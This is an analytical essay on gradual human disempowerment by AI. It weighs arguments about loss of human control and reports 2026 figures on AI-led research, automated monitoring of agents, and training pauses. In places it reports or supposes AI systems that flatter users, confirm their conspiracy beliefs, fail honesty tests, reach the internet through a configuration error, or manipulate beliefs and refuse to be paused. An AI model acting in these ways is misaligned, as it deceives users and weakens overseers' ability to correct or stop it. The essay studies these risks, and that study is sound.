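People could recover from a temporary loss of influence, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence, and they must also permanently lose any realistic means of restoring it. A country that let AI run its railways would not meet the second condition if parliament could still put engineers back in charge. The country might meet it if parliament kept the legal power to do this but no engineers knew how to run a railway and nobody could train new ones.

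The loss of control could be permanent because people would also lose the means of reversing it. Strikes and boycotts would no longer be effective, and reform would need officials who understood the systems they were reforming. Kulveit and colleagues call the result "effectively irreversible". This argument is convincing for the late stages, but the early stages could last for decades, and people would still have most of these means during that time.

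The claim that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe is harder to defend. Carlsmith thought humanity's permanent loss of power would almost certainly be an existential catastrophe, but he was considering AI systems that had seized power for their own purposes. In the gradual account, the systems might be benign. 80,000 Hours accepts that some versions of gradual disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society managed by benevolent AI. Davidson goes further and says it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to AI that people had good reason to trust. He compares letting humans make the decisions in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big ones.

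The paper's argument therefore also depends on the systems pursuing something bad for people. The paper says they would pursue profit, growth or state power, and that these goals have benefited people largely because institutions needed people. That is a good reason to expect some neglect, but it doesn't show how severe it would be. A tiny share of a much larger economy could still leave people richer than before, though they could not stop anyone from taking that share. For people to die out, something would also have to want the land and energy that kept them alive, and laws and any remaining goodwill would have to fail to stop it from taking them.

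### Couldn't people ask their AI to prevent it?

If AI systems do what their users want, a worried minister could ask one whether her government was losing control and what to do about it. Davidson finds it hard to see how the American and Chinese presidents and the heads of AI companies could lose power if they had truthful advisers warning them. He also points out that people would have time to understand a gradual problem and respond to it, with powerful AI to help them.

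But good advice may not be enough. The AI might tell the minister that her government needed radical reform, which she could not carry out alone. Leaders today often choose bad advisers. Truthful AI might even be hard to buy. Making the best case he could for the other side, Davidson imagined companies selling systems that flattered users and played down future risks, because customers preferred them.

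*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that AI can shape the values it is supposed to follow. If a man's AI companion spends ten years persuading him that human control is old-fashioned, a system that then does exactly what he wants will not protect human control.

### Does the argument need misaligned AI?

Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of the argument either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He guesses that if researchers solved alignment, a future in which everyone lost power would be about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He describes his notes as rough.

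The answer depends partly on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI does what humanity would want after careful reflection, both sides agree there is little to worry about. The paper's defenders use a weaker meaning, in which a system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. They think gradual disempowerment could still happen with AI that is aligned in this sense. Davidson disagrees, so the two sides differ on more than the definition.

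This is clearest in a government. If its AI systems obeyed the president personally, the president could become a dictator. If they served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving decisions that nobody had really made. Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals, or why systems that served the state wouldn't pursue its formal aim of protecting its people. These hard questions for the paper make the concentration of power look more likely, though that would still leave nearly everyone without influence.

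Trying to defend the argument himself, Davidson imagines about 20 leading AI companies whose systems do not seek power but are somewhat misaligned. To stay competitive, people have to use systems that give them a tiny part of the value produced and direct the rest towards worthless aims. Ideologies that justify this arrangement become widespread. He finds the story coherent, but doubts that culture would change so much, or that such mild misalignment would last while millions of AI researchers worked on it.

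By contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if AI reliably serves its users and developers. He thinks people would be unlikely to survive it for long.

### Were people ever in control?

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), calls the argument one of the smarter ones he has seen but asks when humans were ever in control. He says one person has never had much bargaining power against a united society, but societies rarely unite against anyone except extreme criminals. AI systems in China and America also seem unlikely to him to collude. He expects checks and balances to last and many people to own AI.

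This objection would be strong against a theory of organised takeover, but the gradual account does not need collusion. The chair makers never cooperate, and more competition makes it harder for any one of them to stop. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* makes a similar point about arms races, in which countries can end up in a situation none of them wanted.

Cowen's question about control is harder to answer. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* also doubts that society serves people well today. It cites political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who studied 1,779 policy issues in the United States between 1981 and 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. The essay concludes that people whose institutions already work badly will be less able to notice and correct a further decline.

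Both criticisms show that human control is weaker than the paper's opening claim suggests, but neither shows that people have nothing to lose. Institutions that nobody controls can ignore people's wishes, but so far they have still needed people as staff, customers and taxpayers. We can't tell from history whether AI will remove that need, because that depends on technology and economics.

### How likely is it?

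Duvenaud puts the chance that humanity will lose much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. 80,000 Hours gives no number and calls the likelihood of the various scenarios "very uncertain". Its reasons for doubt include that helpful AI might solve the problem by default, that some loss of influence might not be an existential catastrophe, and that there might be no good solutions to work on. It still thinks the problem could be very important and that more people should study it, which is sensible on the present evidence. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* complained that the paper's scenarios and factual claims were not concrete enough. Without that detail, the probability is very hard to judge.

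### Measuring influence

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track human and AI influence over the economy, culture and politics. Researchers could, for example, measure the share of major business decisions that AI systems make. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the group's research priorities also include distinguishing helpful AI from AI that displaces people, and finding the points beyond which human influence is critically weakened.

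Progress has been limited. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report published in April, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) say that no widely accepted measures exist. They propose a model of which coalitions can decide an outcome, based on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. For example, if AI systems hold two seats on a five-member committee that decides by majority, and they vote together, the three people can outvote them only if all three agree. If AI systems hold three seats and vote together, the two people can't win even if they agree.

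*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives formulas for a cultural index with four parts: who produces culture, who selects it, how much time people spend with each other instead of with AI, and how varied AI's output is. The production score is 1 minus AI's weighted share of people's attention. If music and news count equally, and AI-made work gets 20 per cent of the attention in music and 60 per cent in news, the score is 0.6. The variety score is less convincing as a measure of human influence, because it is at its maximum whenever AI's output is at least as varied as human culture normally is, even if people no longer make any culture.

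*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI system that can only give advice to one user, and argues that its power over the user grows as they stop second-guessing it. Suppose the user checks every answer at first, and becomes 2 per cent less likely to check after each one. After 100 answers, the chance that they check the next one is about 13 per cent. A safety test before release could show that no single answer would do much harm and still miss this decline in checking.

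*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops the idea that a measure of human power could also serve as a goal for AI. By the paper's own account, a system with this goal might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused, which would defeat much of the purpose.

Counting how much people use AI would not solve the problem. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that everyone could use AI to write all their code without losing any important kind of power, and suggests interviewing users as well. For the chair company, the number of decisions it has delegated matters less than how hard it would be to take them back. It could test this by having people run purchasing for a month.

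## Who makes the decisions now?

Some of the most detailed figures on delegation come from the companies that build AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level at which Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

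Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by that definition Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent. Anthropic said that none of the work it measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so a model that overestimates AI's contribution would inflate the index. METR (2026) found a measurement error in an earlier Anthropic risk report, in which the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. Such errors could easily move the 26 per cent figure by several points, but they are unlikely to explain the whole rise since February.

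### Leading a task and choosing it

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from agents for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. Yet over the six months to mid-August, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, but it also implies that agents finished a good many tasks of this length without help.

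OpenAI says people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of the text its agents produced was high-level planning. This is weaker evidence of human control than it seems, because a plan takes few words. An agent might write 50,000 lines of code to carry out a decision that fits in one sentence. People can also lose influence over a choice that is formally theirs. If an agent runs 200 experiments and recommends three, it has rejected 197 of them before the researcher picks one.

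Much of the supervision is automatic too. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and software screened every action before it happened, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The software blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions in a month, or about one in 47,000. Mint reports that a second system checks what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person. Staff also read the code that Claude writes, but there is now so much that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

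### Twice as fast

Delegating work to AI seems to be speeding up AI development. After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

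In informal polls, staff using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if individuals did gain that much, the company could gain much less. If AI made people 12 times faster at 55 per cent of the work and no faster at the rest, the whole job would go about twice as fast.

METR found that people remained in control and used AI mostly as a research assistant, but it also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon" (quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown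 Calls* (2026). He said that details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined "High" as roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such an assistant takes over a lot of work, but the researcher still decides what to work on.

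### Asking Claude what to do

Outside the laboratories, many people hand AI decisions about their own lives. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues, searches 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones that could harm users by leaving them with false beliefs, making moral judgements for them, or taking over actions that ought to express their own values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, since a driver who has GPS is no worse off for no longer being able to navigate by the stars. But someone who lets Claude write every message to a partner may end up in a relationship that doesn't reflect what they feel.

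Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Some users came to believe in conspiracies against them after Claude confirmed their suspicions. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and that they later regretted. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

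The researchers saw only single conversations, so they would miss a user who regretted the message a week later and never told Claude. Claude models also classified the conversations. More than 95 per cent of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since it counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement. The study also measures harm to individuals, which is narrower than delegation, so its figures would leave out a woman who lets Claude plan her career and is happy with the plan.

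Users approved of the risky conversations more than ordinary ones. This counts against Davidson's argument that people will stay in charge of AI because they are its customers, since some customers evidently like being told what to do. Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, the share that were risky also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who sends feedback could explain the rise.

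### Do people overrule the machine?

Someone who takes AI's advice is still in control if they would notice bad advice and reject it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the 40 in the main set wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group got 46 per cent right and the least experienced got 20 per cent.

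Doctors may be more careful with a real patient. But a good AI system would be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and people who rarely find errors may stop looking for them.

Overruling algorithms more often would not necessarily improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 2023) studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice on bail. Nine in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the rest did better. A court that wanted fewer mistakes might therefore tell most of its judges to follow the algorithm, but it would then have fewer people able to object if the algorithm went badly wrong.

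### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case that people will keep control. It distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption. Adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rearrange whole buildings designed around a central steam engine. Where mistakes can kill people, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

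Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to shift towards specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as industrial workers went from lifting things to operating machines that lifted them. They think supervisors can control a system without being cleverer than it, by using audits, monitoring and strict limits on what it can access. They add that no sensible organisation would give a system an important job before it had proved reliable in a minor one.

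Much of what happened in 2026 fits this account. Payroll data showed no widespread job losses, and AI raised coding activity several times more than software releases. Even at Anthropic, "leading" a task means a person specified it and is supervising. METR's finding that progress has doubled also fits, because it concerns AI methods and is little evidence of how fast hospitals or banks will adopt them.

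The account looks weaker inside the AI companies, where the share of work that AI led rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. These companies are unusual because their staff know the tools well, they can test most of their work quickly, and they don't need a regulator's permission to use AI on it. But their choices determine which systems everyone else gets. They have also automated much of the supervision that Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to do.

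The break-in at Hugging Face is mixed evidence. It counts against the idea that companies limit a system's access until it has proved reliable, but Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the isolation was faulty and that the remedy was ordinary security. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can control such systems, but it gives less reassurance that companies will take precautions before something goes wrong. METR and Redwood Research have since found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

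There is already some evidence against one of their more specific predictions, that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI increased donations three times as much as a professional fundraiser did. But the sums were only pennies, and giving to charity is not clearly against anyone's interests.

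### People can still stop the machines

The events of 2026 leave little doubt that AI companies can stop training and testing their models. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In September, after a research model got onto the internet through a configuration error, OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. The companies have not disclosed any case of an AI system resisting these measures.

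Stopping work on one model does not necessarily slow a company down. In August, OpenAI restricted where Astra could run because of signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. OpenAI reports that researchers moved much of it to other models, whose share rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2 per cent. A rule meant to slow AI development would therefore have to cover a company's total computing power, or at least every model above some level of ability.

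OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed honesty and other tests, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model's successor came out less than two months later, a few days before Anthropic was due to go public. The delay cost OpenAI some sales but gave rivals little time to take advantage.

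Stopping may also become harder as researchers lose practice at the work they delegate, as at the chair company. But AI led only a quarter of the work at Anthropic in August, and most of the staff who used to do that work were presumably still there.

### Who wants to go first?

Companies are much less willing to slow down for long if their competitors do not. In an essay published on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, followed by coordination among companies and then among countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone.

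METR was collecting its data at Anthropic when the essay appeared, and the company was still moving at about twice its earlier speed at the end of October, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is what you would expect from the essay's argument, though it looks hypocritical. Amodei was asking everyone to slow down together, and Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had slowed down alone. A joint statement that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced on his website describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". It adds that the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow progress deliberately.

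Faster progress increases the pressure not to pause. If a company is improving its models at twice the old rate, it loses what used to be four weeks of progress in a two-week pause. Faster progress also makes a pause more useful, because more new abilities arrive between one safety review and the next. The company bears most of the loss itself but shares the benefit with everyone.

Other executives agreed with Amodei more about the danger than about the remedy. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that AI companies would pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers. Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

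Evaluators could help with the competition problem if they could assure each company that its rivals had slowed down. To do that, they would need to see how each company divides its computing power. Anthropic says that in a sample week in July, safety received about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research, and 12 per cent of the computing power for research that AI carried out itself. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power, but the company dropped that check before METR reached any conclusions, according to the website Globaia. The embedded evaluators are part of a separate scheme, and Anthropic says their access will be comparable to its own employees'. If they get that access, they could confirm a slowdown without publishing anything that would help a competitor.

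The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September relies on similar checks. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor's warning might worry investors, particularly at a company about to sell shares, but the accord is voluntary, and a company that ignored the warning would break no law. It would also have little reason to fear a future law, since Trump ruled out strong regulation again in November.

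Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it.

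These powers do not depend on a company's willingness to cooperate, and they apply to every company that sells in Europe, so complying puts no company at a disadvantage there. They are less suited to slowing AI research, because the Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A company that had to withdraw a model from Europe could probably keep using it in California to build the next one.
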